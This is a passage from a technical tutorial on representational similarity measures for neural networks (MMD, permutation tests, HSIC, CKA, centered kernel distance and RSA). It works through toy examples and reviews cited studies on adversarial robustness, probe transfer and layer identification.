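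The witness function also shows where two distributions differ, which the distance alone doesn't. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. It is negative in the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution is denser, and positive in between.

### Testing whether the difference could be chance

Four activations are very little evidence, even though their MMD² of 1.16 looks large. A permutation test pools the activations, splits them into new pairs of groups of the original sizes, and recomputes MMD² for each split. If day and night make no difference to the neuron, the observed grouping is as likely as any other. The p-value is the fraction of groupings, including the observed one, whose MMD² is at least as large as the observed value.

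Four activations allow only three groupings:

| Grouping | Biased MMD² | Unbiased MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} (observed) | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.57 | −0.12 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.22 | −0.64 |

The observed grouping has the largest value of the three, so p = 1/3. With only three groupings, p could not be lower, even if the night activations had been 1,000 and 1,001. The lowest possible p-value is 1/10 with three activations per set and 1/35 with four, so at least four per set are needed to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

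The unbiased estimates in the table average zero, apart from rounding. The biased ones average 0.65, so a biased MMD² well above zero is normal in a sample this small, even when the labels are arbitrary.

With larger samples there are too many groupings to list, so researchers draw some at random. If b of w random groupings give a value at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(w + 1), where the added 1 counts the observed grouping. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves when this formula is exact. Much software reports b/w instead. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) criticizes this because b/w understates the p-value by about 1/w and can be zero. With 1,000 random groupings, the lowest valid p-value is 1/1,001.

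The test requires little computation once the Gram matrix of the pooled activations is available. Each regrouping changes only which entries count as within a set and which as between sets, so the kernel values don't have to be recomputed.

### When two sets share coordinates

MMD compares positions, so both sets of activations must use the same coordinates. Rotating the toy layer leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, but with σ = 5 it raises the layer's biased MMD² from the original from 0 to 0.29.

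Activations from one layer of one network always share a space, even when they come from two kinds of input. *Attention Dispersion in Dynamic Graph Transformers* (2026) studied models that predict links in graphs that change over time. On nine datasets, it computed the MMD between a trained model's features for the training period and for the later test period. The values ran from below 0.30 to above 0.69, and three models performed worse on datasets with higher MMD, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.93. The datasets also differ in many other ways, so these correlations don't show that the shift between periods caused the errors.

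A third network can also supply the shared space. Researchers can run texts from two generators through the same frozen encoder, even if the generators have nothing in common internally. *Open CDLM* (2026) uses GPT-2-large as the encoder and computes the squared MMD between real texts and each generator's output. It keeps the preprocessing and bandwidth fixed for all generators in a comparison so that their scores are comparable. These scores compare the texts and do not measure similarity between the generators' own hidden layers.

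Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is less certain. Both versions start with the same weights and therefore the same coordinates, but how comparable they remain depends on the training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured this for four language models and their successors. In the available checkpoints, reinforcement learning had barely changed the activations, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 between the old and new activations for each prompt. Distillation, which here meant training on texts written by a stronger model, lowered the similarity to between 0.79 and 0.96. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 30 to 35 degrees under distillation and by 17 to 34 degrees under instruction tuning.

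These rotations had little effect on the performance of linear probes. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe prompts on the original models and applied them unchanged to the successors. The chance that a probe scored a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The coordinates therefore stayed comparable enough for the same probe to keep working, and an MMD between such models would have some meaning. But MMD also responds when activations move in directions that don't affect the probe's score, so a high value wouldn't show that the probe had stopped working.

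In the same experiments, a few coordinates with very large values dominated the comparison of raw activations. In one model family, the cosine between the old and new safety directions varied from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos used. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the original model fixed this. The large coordinates would also dominate the distances in a Gaussian kernel, so the same rescaling is sensible before computing MMD. Both sets need the same divisors, because standardizing each set separately would erase differences in spread that MMD should detect.

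Independently trained networks don't meet the condition. If their layers have the same width, the formula still returns a number, but that number depends on the arbitrary order and direction of each network's axes. One would first have to align the layers, for example by matching neurons or by finding the rotation that brings the two sets of activations closest together on shared inputs.

The alignment and the MMD should use different inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, an invertible map can turn almost any representation into any other. An alignment that flexible would reduce the MMD to zero on the inputs used to fit it, however different the networks were.

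### Layers along a residual stream

Two layers of the same transformer fall between these cases. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) treats the stream as one shared space that every component reads from and writes to through linear maps. The stream has the same width throughout, and its value after layer 20 is its value after layer 5 plus the outputs of layers 6 through 20. The MMD between the two layers is therefore clearly defined.

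The choice of axes for the stream as a whole is still arbitrary. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that one can rotate the entire stream and absorb the rotation into the neighbouring weights without changing what the model computes. Two separately trained transformers therefore need not share axes. But within one transformer, such a rotation turns every layer in the same way, so it doesn't change the Gaussian MMD between two layers.

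A harder problem is that a transformer may represent the same information in different directions at different depths. The logit lens reads a middle layer by applying the model's final output step to it directly. According to *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), drift limits this method, because middle layers may not line up with the output step. Later methods correct for this with a learned linear map and shift. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites evidence that consecutive layers match almost perfectly under a linear map. This suggests that they carry much the same information, but the match appears only after fitting the map, and MMD compares the activations without fitting one. A high MMD between distant layers could therefore mean that the model has computed something new, or that it has moved old information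 to new directions.

*Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing every layer with the same reference. It scales each token's activation to length 1 and computes the MMD² between these vectors and points drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. Rotation doesn't change the uniform distribution, so rotating a layer's activations doesn't affect its score. In several pretrained models, the scores formed a U shape across layers, with the middle layers closest to uniform. The score measures how evenly a layer's scaled activations are spread over the sphere, but two layers with equal scores can still differ in other ways.

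### Clean and perturbed images

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an input to cause a mistake, and adversarial training defends against such attacks by training on attacked inputs. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) asked whether a network that stays accurate under attack also keeps its representations unchanged.

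They trained 48 small networks to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each had two hidden ReLU layers, of 128 and 64 neurons, and trained on the same 1,000 images for 50 epochs. Three networks saw only clean images. The other 45 covered three kinds of attack at five strengths, with three random seeds for each combination. All the attacks take one step based on the gradient, which gives the direction in pixel space that increases the network's error fastest:

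- FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
- The ℓ₂ attack moves the image a distance ε along the gradient.
- The ℓ∞ attack moves the pixel with the largest gradient by ε and the others in proportion, so most pixels move much less.

For each network, Ismalej and colleagues recorded the activations of the 64-neuron layer for 1,000 clean test images and for the attacked versions of the same images. They computed the biased MMD² with a Gaussian kernel, setting the bandwidth from the median distance between the pooled activations, and ran a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles. Each pair of sets came from the same network, so the two sets shared coordinates. With a median bandwidth, multiplying all the activations by a constant leaves MMD unchanged, so it is reasonable to compare MMD values across networks even though the activations are not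 comparable.

For their main measurements, Ismalej and colleagues first reduced the 64 neuron values to three coordinates with M-PHATE, a method that tries to preserve both neighbourhoods and large-scale structure. They linked each clean image to its attacked version in this step. They also report MMD for the raw activations.

The ℓ∞-trained networks were the most robust by the usual standard, accuracy under the attack used in training. At the highest attack strength, they lost 17.3 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 32.6 for the FGSM-trained networks and 39.8 for the ℓ₂-trained ones. But they came last of the three on the geometric measures in M-PHATE coordinates. At the same strength, averaged over the attacks, only 30% of attacked images in these networks had their clean version among their ten nearest clean neighbours. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that defences can rank in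 opposite orders on robust accuracy and on the stability of their representations.

Much of this reversal comes from differences in attack strength. At the highest setting, FGSM changed an image by an average distance of 2.63, the ℓ₂ attack by 1.50 and the ℓ∞ attack by only 0.64, so the ℓ∞-trained networks had the easiest test. The table compares all the networks under the same two attacks at that setting, with results averaged over three seeds.

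| Trained on | Accuracy lost to FGSM (points) | MMD² under FGSM, raw | Accuracy lost to ℓ₂ (points) | MMD² under ℓ₂, raw | MMD² under ℓ₂, M-PHATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.6 | 0.0341 | 80.1 | 0.0152 | 0.0206 |
| FGSM | 32.6 | 0.0091 | 47.0 | 0.0089 | 0.0076 |
| ℓ₂ | 41.2 | 0.0146 | 39.8 | 0.0072 | 0.0076 |
| ℓ∞ | 72.1 | 0.0171 | 66.6 | 0.0065 | 0.0140 |

Under FGSM, accuracy and raw MMD² rank the networks in the same order, with the FGSM-trained networks best and the undefended ones worst. Under the ℓ₂ attack, the MMD² ranking depends on the coordinates. The ℓ∞-trained networks have the highest MMD² of the three defences after M-PHATE but the lowest in the raw activations, though the margin there is within the variation between seeds. They still lost far more accuracy than the other two. Many images can cross a decision boundary, changing the network's answers, while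 the distribution as a whole moves only slightly.

The p-values also need careful interpretation, because the test is designed for independent samples and Ismalej and colleagues apply it to matched pairs. They interpret a value near 1 as a sign that the attack left the representation essentially unchanged, but p can equal 1 even when the attack moves every activation in the same direction. Suppose two clean images give activations of 0 and 3, and the attack raises them to 0.1 and 3.1. With σ = 1, the biased MMD² is 0.0045 for the true grouping and 0.0054 and 1.97 for the other two. The true grouping has the smallest value, so p = 1. This happens because pairing makes the two sets more alike than independent samples would be, and shuffling breaks up the pairs.

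The pairing of clean and attacked images affects the study's results. When the ℓ∞-trained networks were tested on ℓ∞ attacks at the second-highest strength, the raw MMD² was 0.00041 and the average p-value was 0.997. Two independent samples of 1,000 clean images would typically give a biased MMD² of about 0.001. Yet the attack had lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 82.1%. Swapping labels only within each pair would account for the pairing, and comparing the attacked images with a separate set of clean ones would make the original test valid.

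The study covers only small networks, one simple dataset and single-step attacks, as its authors acknowledge. It supports using MMD alongside accuracy, as long as all networks are tested with the same attack, but its evidence that the two measures rank defences in opposite orders is weaker than it first appears.

### Detecting attacks, removing layers and flagging false answers

In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied using MMD to detect attacks on a working image classifier. The defender keeps a reference set of clean images and tests whether a batch of incoming images has the same distribution of activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer. With batches of 100 attacked images, an MMD test detected the attack 91% of the time. The detection rate fell to 78% with batches of 50 and 59% with batches of 20.

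The activations of attacked images were much more spread out than those of clean ones, but the MMD values of clean and attacked batches largely overlapped. This is a weakness of small samples, since a Gaussian kernel would detect a difference in spread given enough data. The formula for MMD² helps explain the overlap. It adds the averages E k(X, X′) and E k(Y, Y′), which measure how tightly each set clusters, so a tight set and a loose one partly cancel out. Zhou and colleagues added a statistic that compares these two averages directly, and another that measures how activations respond to random noise. At a moderate attack strength, the combined test detected nearly all attacked batches of just ten images. Like any test of this kind, it can also flag harmless changes in the inputs.

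MMD can also show how editing a model affects its later layers. In *Hopscotch*, Eyceoz, Nayak and colleagues (2025) removed some of the attention blocks from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and trained a few scaling factors to compensate. The original weights stayed frozen, so the two versions could be compared in the same coordinates. At layer 19, the MMD between the edited and original models' activations was 0.26 without the scaling factors and 0.11 with them. At layer 28, scaling lowered it from 0.62 to 0.40, and at layer 4 it made almost no difference (0.35 without and 0.34 with).

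The scaled model kept about 97% to 99% of the original's benchmark performance, depending on how many blocks were removed and excluding one mathematics score that rose. Its performance hardly changed even though its hidden states still differed measurably from the original's. Here, MMD is good evidence that scaling brought the activations closer to the original's, but it is a poor guide to how much the remaining difference matters.

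Attempts to detect false statements from hidden states have had less success. In *MMD-Flagger*, Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025) sampled a language model's answers to the same question at ten temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. They used MMD to compare each set with the model's standard answer, expecting the curve of MMD against temperature to dip more deeply for false answers. With hidden states, the method's score for telling false answers from true ones ranged from 0.36 to 0.57 across three models, where 0.5 is chance. Adding other features raised the score to 0.75 and 0.62 for two of the models but lowered it from 0.57 to 0.52 for the third. Each temperature had only five answers, which is very few for estimating a distribution in thousands of dimensions.

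### What an MMD of zero leaves open

Even with unlimited data and a characteristic kernel, an MMD of zero shows only that two sets of activations have the same distribution. It doesn't show that the same inputs produced the same activations. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the toy layer as follows:

| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | (10, 10) |
| B | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| C | (10, 10) | (5, 0) |

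The set of three activation vectors is the same before and after, so the biased MMD is zero for every kernel. But A and C have swapped vectors, so any later layer that treated them differently will now process each as it did the other. The arrangement of the inputs has also changed, with the inner product of A and B going from 0 to 50 and that of B and C from 50 to 0.

Fine-tuning can cause similar but less regular rearrangements. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tracked a language model's representations of particular entities as the model learned new facts. For entities outside the training data, the average cosine distance between the old and new representations reached about 11%. The distances between entities also changed, so the representations had not all moved together. The study could detect these changes because it recorded which representation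 belonged to which entity, information that MMD discards.

MMD can still take the pairs into account, but it has to compare different distributions. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) notes that HSIC is an MMD between the distribution of the pairs and the distribution they would have if the two members of each pair were independent.

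## Comparing how two networks arrange the same inputs

Two separately trained networks have no common coordinates, but they can process the same inputs. Suppose a researcher runs n photographs through both networks, in the same order, and computes a Gram matrix for one layer of each, K for the first network and L for the second. Corresponding entries of K and L refer to the same pair of photographs, even if the two layers have different widths.

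HSIC, CKA and centered kernel distance (CKD) all compare K and L using the same inner product. For example, suppose a layer of two neurons maps four inputs to the corners of a square: A = (1, 1), B = (1, −1), C = (−1, 1) and D = (−1, −1). With the linear kernel, each input has a similarity of 2 to itself, 0 to the two neighbouring corners and −2 to the opposite corner. Every row of this Gram matrix sums to zero, so the matrix is already centered.

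### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

One way to compare two tables of numbers is to multiply the matching entries and add up the products. The total is large when pairs of inputs with high similarity in one network also have high similarity in the other. For symmetric matrices, this total equals tr(KL), the sum of the diagonal entries of KL. Centering both matrices first gives tr(HKH·HLH). Centering twice has the same effect as centering once, so HH = H, and moving a factor from one end of a product to the other doesn't change the trace. The expression therefore simplifies to tr(KHLH), and HSIC divides it by a constant:

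HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)².

The square's Gram matrix has eight nonzero entries, each 2 or −2, so their squares add up to 32. The HSIC of the layer with itself is 32/9, or about 3.56.

With the linear kernel, HSIC also has a meaning in terms of neurons. If X and Y are the centered activation matrices, then

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ||YᵀX||²,

where the last expression is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. Each entry, divided by n − 1, is the covariance between one neuron from each network. Linear HSIC is therefore the sum of the squared covariances over all such pairs of neurons. Kornblith and colleagues use this identity to connect the two ways of comparing layers: comparing the similarities between inputs gives the same number as comparing every neuron with every other, and neither requires a matching.

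Other kernels use functions of the activations in place of single neurons. The review *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) describes HSIC intuitively as applying many random nonlinear functions to each variable and averaging the squared covariances between the results.

### HSIC as an MMD between true and mismatched pairs

HSIC began as a test of whether two variables are independent, and Muandet and colleagues explain how to treat this test as a comparison of two distributions. Here, both distributions are over pairs (x, y) that contain one activation from each network. In a true pair, both activations come from the same input, while in a mismatched pair, they come from two inputs drawn independently. If the activations in one network carry no information about those in the other, true and mismatched pairs have the same distribution.

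An MMD between the two distributions needs a kernel for pairs. The product k(x, x′)l(y, y′) is one, where k and l are the kernels for the two layers. The formula for MMD² then has three averages:

- Between two true pairs (X, Y) and (X′, Y′), the average similarity is E[k(X, X′)l(Y, Y′)].
- Between two mismatched pairs, the x and y parts are independent, so the average splits into E[k(X, X′)]·E[l(Y, Y′)].
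- Between a true pair (X, Y) and a mismatched one, it is E[k̄(X)·l̄(Y)], where k̄(X) is the average similarity of X to a random activation in its own network, and l̄(Y) is the same for Y.

In *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012) define the population value of HSIC as the sum of the averages within each distribution minus twice the average between them.

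Replacing the expectations with sample averages gives tr(KHLH)/n². Dividing by (n − 1)² instead makes the result larger by a factor of n²/(n − 1)², which depends only on the number of inputs, n. For the square, the two values are 2 and 3.56.

This MMD is well defined for layers with different coordinates and even different widths, because true and mismatched pairs both consist of an activation from the first network and one from the second. *A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test* (2022) notes that researchers usually test whether an HSIC value is significant by shuffling the pairing many times.

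The activations of two trained networks that process the same photographs are rarely independent, so the size of HSIC is more informative than a test of independence. But that size depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying one layer's activations by 2 multiplies linear HSIC by 4. Tripling only the second neuron of the square gives the corners (±1, ±3), and the HSIC between this stretched layer and the original is 160/9, or 17.8. This is five times the HSIC between the original layer and itself, so a larger HSIC does not necessarily mean that two layers are more similar.

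### Centered kernel alignment

CKA removes the effect of scale by dividing by each layer's HSIC with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L)/√(HSIC(K, K)·HSIC(L, L)).

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices, each written as a vector of n² numbers. The constant (n − 1)² cancels. Unlike cosines in general, CKA is never negative, because HSIC is a squared distance between embeddings.

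CKA equals 1 only if the centered Gram matrices are proportional. With the linear kernel, this means one layer is a rotated, shifted and uniformly rescaled copy of the other, apart from any neurons or directions in which the activations don't vary. With the Gaussian kernel, uniform rescaling leaves CKA unchanged only if the bandwidth scales with the activations. Kornblith and colleagues ensured this by setting the bandwidth to a fraction of the median distance between the inputs' activations.

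A linear CKA of 0 means that no neuron in one layer covaries with any neuron in the other, but the layers can still be closely related. Suppose a second network has a single neuron that outputs 1 for A and D and −1 for B and C. Its output shows whether the two neurons of the square have the same value, so the square's activations determine it completely. But its covariance with each of them is zero, so linear CKA is 0. Gaussian CKA with σ = 1 is 0.47, because the Gaussian kernel also responds to nonlinear relationships.

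### Centered kernel distance

HSIC is an inner product between centered Gram matrices, so it also defines a distance between them. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, give this distance its name, though they point out that the metric itself is older:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2HSIC(K, L).

Their definition differs from the earlier formulas by dividing by n² instead of (n − 1)² and by dividing each linear Gram matrix by the number of neurons in the layer. CKD² is then the average squared difference between matching entries of the two centered, scaled matrices. Dividing by the number of neurons prevents a difference in width alone from creating a distance. If a layer contains two copies of every neuron in the square, its Gram matrix doubles, and its CKD² from the original would be 2 without this scaling but is 0 with it.

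CKD is also an MMD, but with neurons in place of inputs as the samples. Xiong and colleagues represent each neuron by its centered responses to the inputs, which neuroscientists call a tuning curve. For two neurons with responses f₁, …, fₙ and g₁, …, gₙ, the kernel is quadratic:

κ(f, g) = ((1/n) Σᵢ fᵢgᵢ)².

The formula for MMD² uses the average of κ within each layer and between the two layers. The square's two neurons have tuning curves (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The kernel is 1 for each neuron with itself and 0 between the two, so its average over the four possible pairs is 0.5, which is also the HSIC of the square with itself under the new scaling. In general, the average of κ over pairs of neurons is the average of their squared covariances, which is what linear HSIC measures, so the MMD² between the two populations of neurons is CKD².

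MMD can compare neurons from different networks when both networks receive the same inputs, because every tuning curve then has one entry per input. But the quadratic kernel is not characteristic, because its mean embedding keeps only the averages of fᵢfⱼ over neurons, which are the entries of the scaled Gram matrix. Two layers can therefore have a CKD of 0 even if none of their neurons match, for example when one layer is a rotation of the other.

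### Four changes to the same layer

To show the differences between the measures more clearly, we change the square in four ways and compare each version with the original. The rotated version turns the square by 45 degrees. The stretched version triples the second neuron's activations, and the enlarged version triples both neurons' activations. In the swapped version, A and B exchange activations. CKA and CKD² use the linear kernel. MMD² uses a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 and treats both layers as if they shared coordinates.

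| Version | MMD² | CKA | CKD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Stretched | 0.53 | 0.78 | 16 |
| Enlarged | 0.56 | 1 | 32 |
| Swapped | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the stretched version, the scaled HSIC is 0.5 for the original layer with itself, 20.5 for the stretched layer with itself and 2.5 between the two. So CKA = 2.5/√(0.5·20.5) = 0.78, and CKD² = 0.5 + 20.5 − 2·2.5 = 16. For the swapped version, the HSIC is 0.5 for each layer with itself and 0.25 between the two, so CKA = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and CKD² = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2·0.25 = 0.5.

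An invertible linear map turns the original layer into the stretched one, so CCA would give a perfect score. CKA and CKD both show a difference because the distances between inputs have changed. A and B are now three times as far apart as A and C, instead of equally far.

CKA and CKD rank the changes differently. The stretched layer has a higher CKA with the original than the swapped layer does, but also a much larger CKD. The enlarged layer has the largest CKD, even though its CKA with the original is 1. A low CKD² therefore doesn't imply a high CKA unless the activations have similar scales.

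In the swapped row, MMD is 0, as it is whenever inputs exchange activations. Both paired measures, CKA and CKD, detect the swap because A, which was opposite D, is now opposite C. They would miss some other swaps, such as one between A and D, which reflects the square and leaves every distance between inputs unchanged. CKA would then stay at 1 and CKD at 0.

### Why large principal components dominate

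CKA scored the stretched layer below 1 because one neuron's activations varied more than the other's. To see how much such differences matter in general, we can split each centered Gram matrix into its principal components. Each component consists of a pattern of responses across the inputs (an eigenvector of length 1) and an eigenvalue that measures how much of the layer's variation follows that pattern. Let K have patterns uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and let L have patterns vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ. Then

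K = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ and L = Σⱼ μⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ.

The trace of uᵢuᵢᵀvⱼvⱼᵀ is (uᵢ·vⱼ)², so linear CKA is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²).

The formula weights each overlap between two patterns by the product of their eigenvalues. If two networks share two patterns, and one pattern accounts for ten times as much variation as the other in both networks, it gets a hundred times the weight. In the square, both eigenvalues are 4, and in the stretched layer they are 4 and 36. The patterns are the same, so the formula gives (4·4 + 4·36)/(√32·√1312) = 0.78, as before.

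CCA does not use the eigenvalues. The mean of its squared correlations is Σᵢⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² divided by the number of neurons in the narrower layer. Linear regression predicts one layer's neurons from the other's and uses only the predicted layer's eigenvalues. The share of variation it explains is Σᵢⱼ λᵢ(uᵢ·vⱼ)²/Σᵢλᵢ.

To see how much these weightings can differ, suppose two layers each have 21 neurons, with one component of eigenvalue 10 and twenty of eigenvalue 1. The large component makes up a third of the total variation. In one case the layers share only the large component, and in the other they share only the twenty small ones. The components they don't share are unrelated.

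| Shared components | CCA | Linear regression | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large one only | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| The twenty small ones only | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Two layers can have a linear CKA of 0.83 while differing in two-thirds of their variation, or a linear CKA of 0.17 while sharing two-thirds of it.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the small components contain. Kornblith and colleagues found that image networks trained on ten classes of pictures from different random starting weights shared mainly their largest components, and that there were far fewer shared components than neurons. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 neurons, the networks shared about ten dimensions, one for each class. A high CKA between such layers mostly reflects agreement about the classes and is weak evidence about finer distinctions, such as those between two photographs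 of dogs.

The weighting also affects results in neuroscience. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares how people's brains and artificial networks respond to scenes. Replacing the study's standard measure with CKA raised alignment in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a region that processes objects and bodies, and lowered it in early visual areas. The paper attributes this shift to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. The overall pattern changed little, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two measures across brain regions.

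Kornblith and colleagues show that replacing each eigenvalue λ with λ/(λ + c) moves the measure from CCA towards CKA as the constant c increases. Every component has the same weight when c = 0, as in CCA, and the weights become nearly proportional to the eigenvalues when c is very large, as in CKA. In the example with one large shared component, setting c = 1 lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.14. Kornblith and colleagues decided against this version for exploratory work because the researcher has to choose c.

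Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, go in the opposite direction. They prove that rescaling a centered Gram matrix and adding a constant can turn it into the transition probabilities of a random walk between inputs, without changing CKA. In the square, a walk that starts at A stays there with probability 1/2, moves to B or C with probability 1/4 each, and can't reach D in one step. Comparing walks of t steps raises each eigenvalue to the power t, which gives the large components even more weight. With two steps, the CKA between the square and its stretched version falls from 0.78 to 0.72.

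### Older measures with the same formula

Several fields had already developed CKA, or something close to it, under other names. Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient (1976) and Tucker's congruence coefficient (1951). Results about those measures therefore apply directly to linear CKA.

The link to distance covariance is less obvious. Distance covariance tests whether two variables are independent by comparing the distances between samples in each variable, without a kernel. Sejdinovic and colleagues prove that it is four times HSIC, if the kernels fit the distances in the following sense:

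ρ(x, x′) = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′).

The terms k(x, x) and k(x′, x′) each depend on only one of the two samples, so centering removes them. Each centered distance table is then −2 times the centered Gram matrix, and multiplying the tables for the two variables gives a factor of 4. Distance correlation normalizes distance covariance in the same way that CKA normalizes HSIC. *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing* (2016) gives this normalized form in terms of kernels.

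Distance correlation with squared Euclidean distances is the same as linear CKA, because the matching kernel is linear. The usual version uses unsquared distances, which correspond to a different kernel and can detect nonlinear relationships. For the swapped square, this version gives 0.84 and linear CKA gives 0.5. Both values are ratios of squared covariances, without a final square root.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method from neuroscience, also compares tables of distances. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, describes RSA as a family of methods in which one chooses how to compare two inputs within a network and how to compare the resulting tables. For the second choice, many studies use the Pearson or Spearman correlation between the entries on one side of the diagonal. In *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel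 Alignment* (2025), Williams proves that RSA gives the same score as CKA if one centers the distance tables and takes their cosine similarity. As with distance covariance, this is because the centered distance table is −2 times the centered Gram matrix, and the common factor cancels in the cosine. Linear CKA corresponds to RSA with squared Euclidean distances.

Without centering, the cosine between two tables of distances tends to be too high, because distances are never negative and so the tables always point in roughly the same direction. Williams shows that for three inputs and two neurons, the uncentered cosine can't fall below 1/3, even when CKA is 0.

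The choice of comparison can change a conclusion completely. Take the square and the single neuron that outputs 1 for A and D and −1 for B and C. The squared distances between inputs are:

| Pairs | Square | Single neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D | 4 | 4 |
| A–D, B–C | 8 | 0 |

The uncentered cosine between the full distance tables is 0.58, which suggests moderate similarity, but CKA is 0. The Pearson correlation between the six distances is −1 because the pairs furthest apart in the square coincide in the other layer. If a study reports "RSA" or "representational similarity" without the exact formula, readers cannot tell which of these it measured.

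### The layer-identification test of 2019

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test for comparing the measures on trained networks, since this algebra doesn't show which works best. The test uses several networks with the same design, trained from different random weights. For a layer in one network, each measure is used to find the most similar layer in another. With a good measure, that should be the layer in the same position.

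The test used ten convolutional networks, a type of image network, each with ten layers. The networks classified small photographs with an average accuracy of 89.4%. Excluding the output layer left nine candidate layers, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

| Measure | Layers correctly matched |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3% |
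| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Singular vector CCA, squared correlations | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, squared correlations | 10.6% |
| CCA, plain correlations | 1.4% |

The gap between HSIC and CKA comes entirely from normalization. Unnormalized HSIC gives higher scores to layers with large activations, just as it gave the square a higher similarity to its stretched copy than to itself. The other measures do better the more they use the eigenvalues. CCA ignores them and does no better than guessing, regression uses those of one layer and does better, and CKA uses those of both layers and does best of the three.

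The results for transformers were less clear. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks to translate English into German and compared the 12 sublayers of the part that reads the English text, using 75,804 tokens. Each sublayer normalizes its input, rescales every neuron by a learned factor, applies either attention or a small feed-forward network, and adds the result to the residual stream. They ran the test after each of these four steps.

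| Measure | After normalizing | After rescaling | After attention or feed-forward | After adding to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.4 of the median distance | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| CCA, squared correlations | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Linear regression | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |

Linear CKA beat CCA at only one of the four points. One likely reason is that these layers have far fewer neurons than there were tokens, so CCA's invariance to linear maps no longer makes almost every pair of layers look alike. The rescaling step raises linear CKA's accuracy by 17 points, but the same invariance keeps CCA's at 87.8%. The learned factors must therefore contain information about a layer's position that is consistent across networks, which CCA can't use.

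The test is a minimum requirement. A measure that can't match a layer to the same layer in a near-identical network is hard to trust, but passing doesn't show that a score of 0.9 means much, or that the measure would detect differences that affect behaviour. A measure may also pass partly because layers at the same depth share features that don't depend on training, such as how much of the image can affect each neuron.

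Finding corresponding layers is still an active research problem. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, trained a network to predict how similar two layers are from their weights, without running any inputs through the models. The network could retrieve similar layers in models it had not been trained on. CKA-based dissimilarity was one of its training targets, so its predictions of that score also emphasize large components, as CKA does.

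### Cosine or distance

For a single pair of layers, the choice between CKA and CKD depends mostly on scale. CKA is safer when different designs produce activations of very different sizes for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Xiong and colleagues list sensitivity to scale as a limitation of CKD and don't recommend CKD over other measures in general. They chose it partly because researchers can estimate CKD², but not CKA, without bias from a sample of inputs and neurons.

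With many networks, it also matters whether the scores behave like distances. Distances satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two points is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The dissimilarity 1 − CKA violates it. For example, CKA is 0.71 between the square and a layer with only its first neuron, 0.71 between the square and a layer with only its second, and 0 between the two single-neuron layers. The dissimilarity between the single-neuron layers is therefore 1, which is more than the sum of their dissimilarities to the square, 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58.

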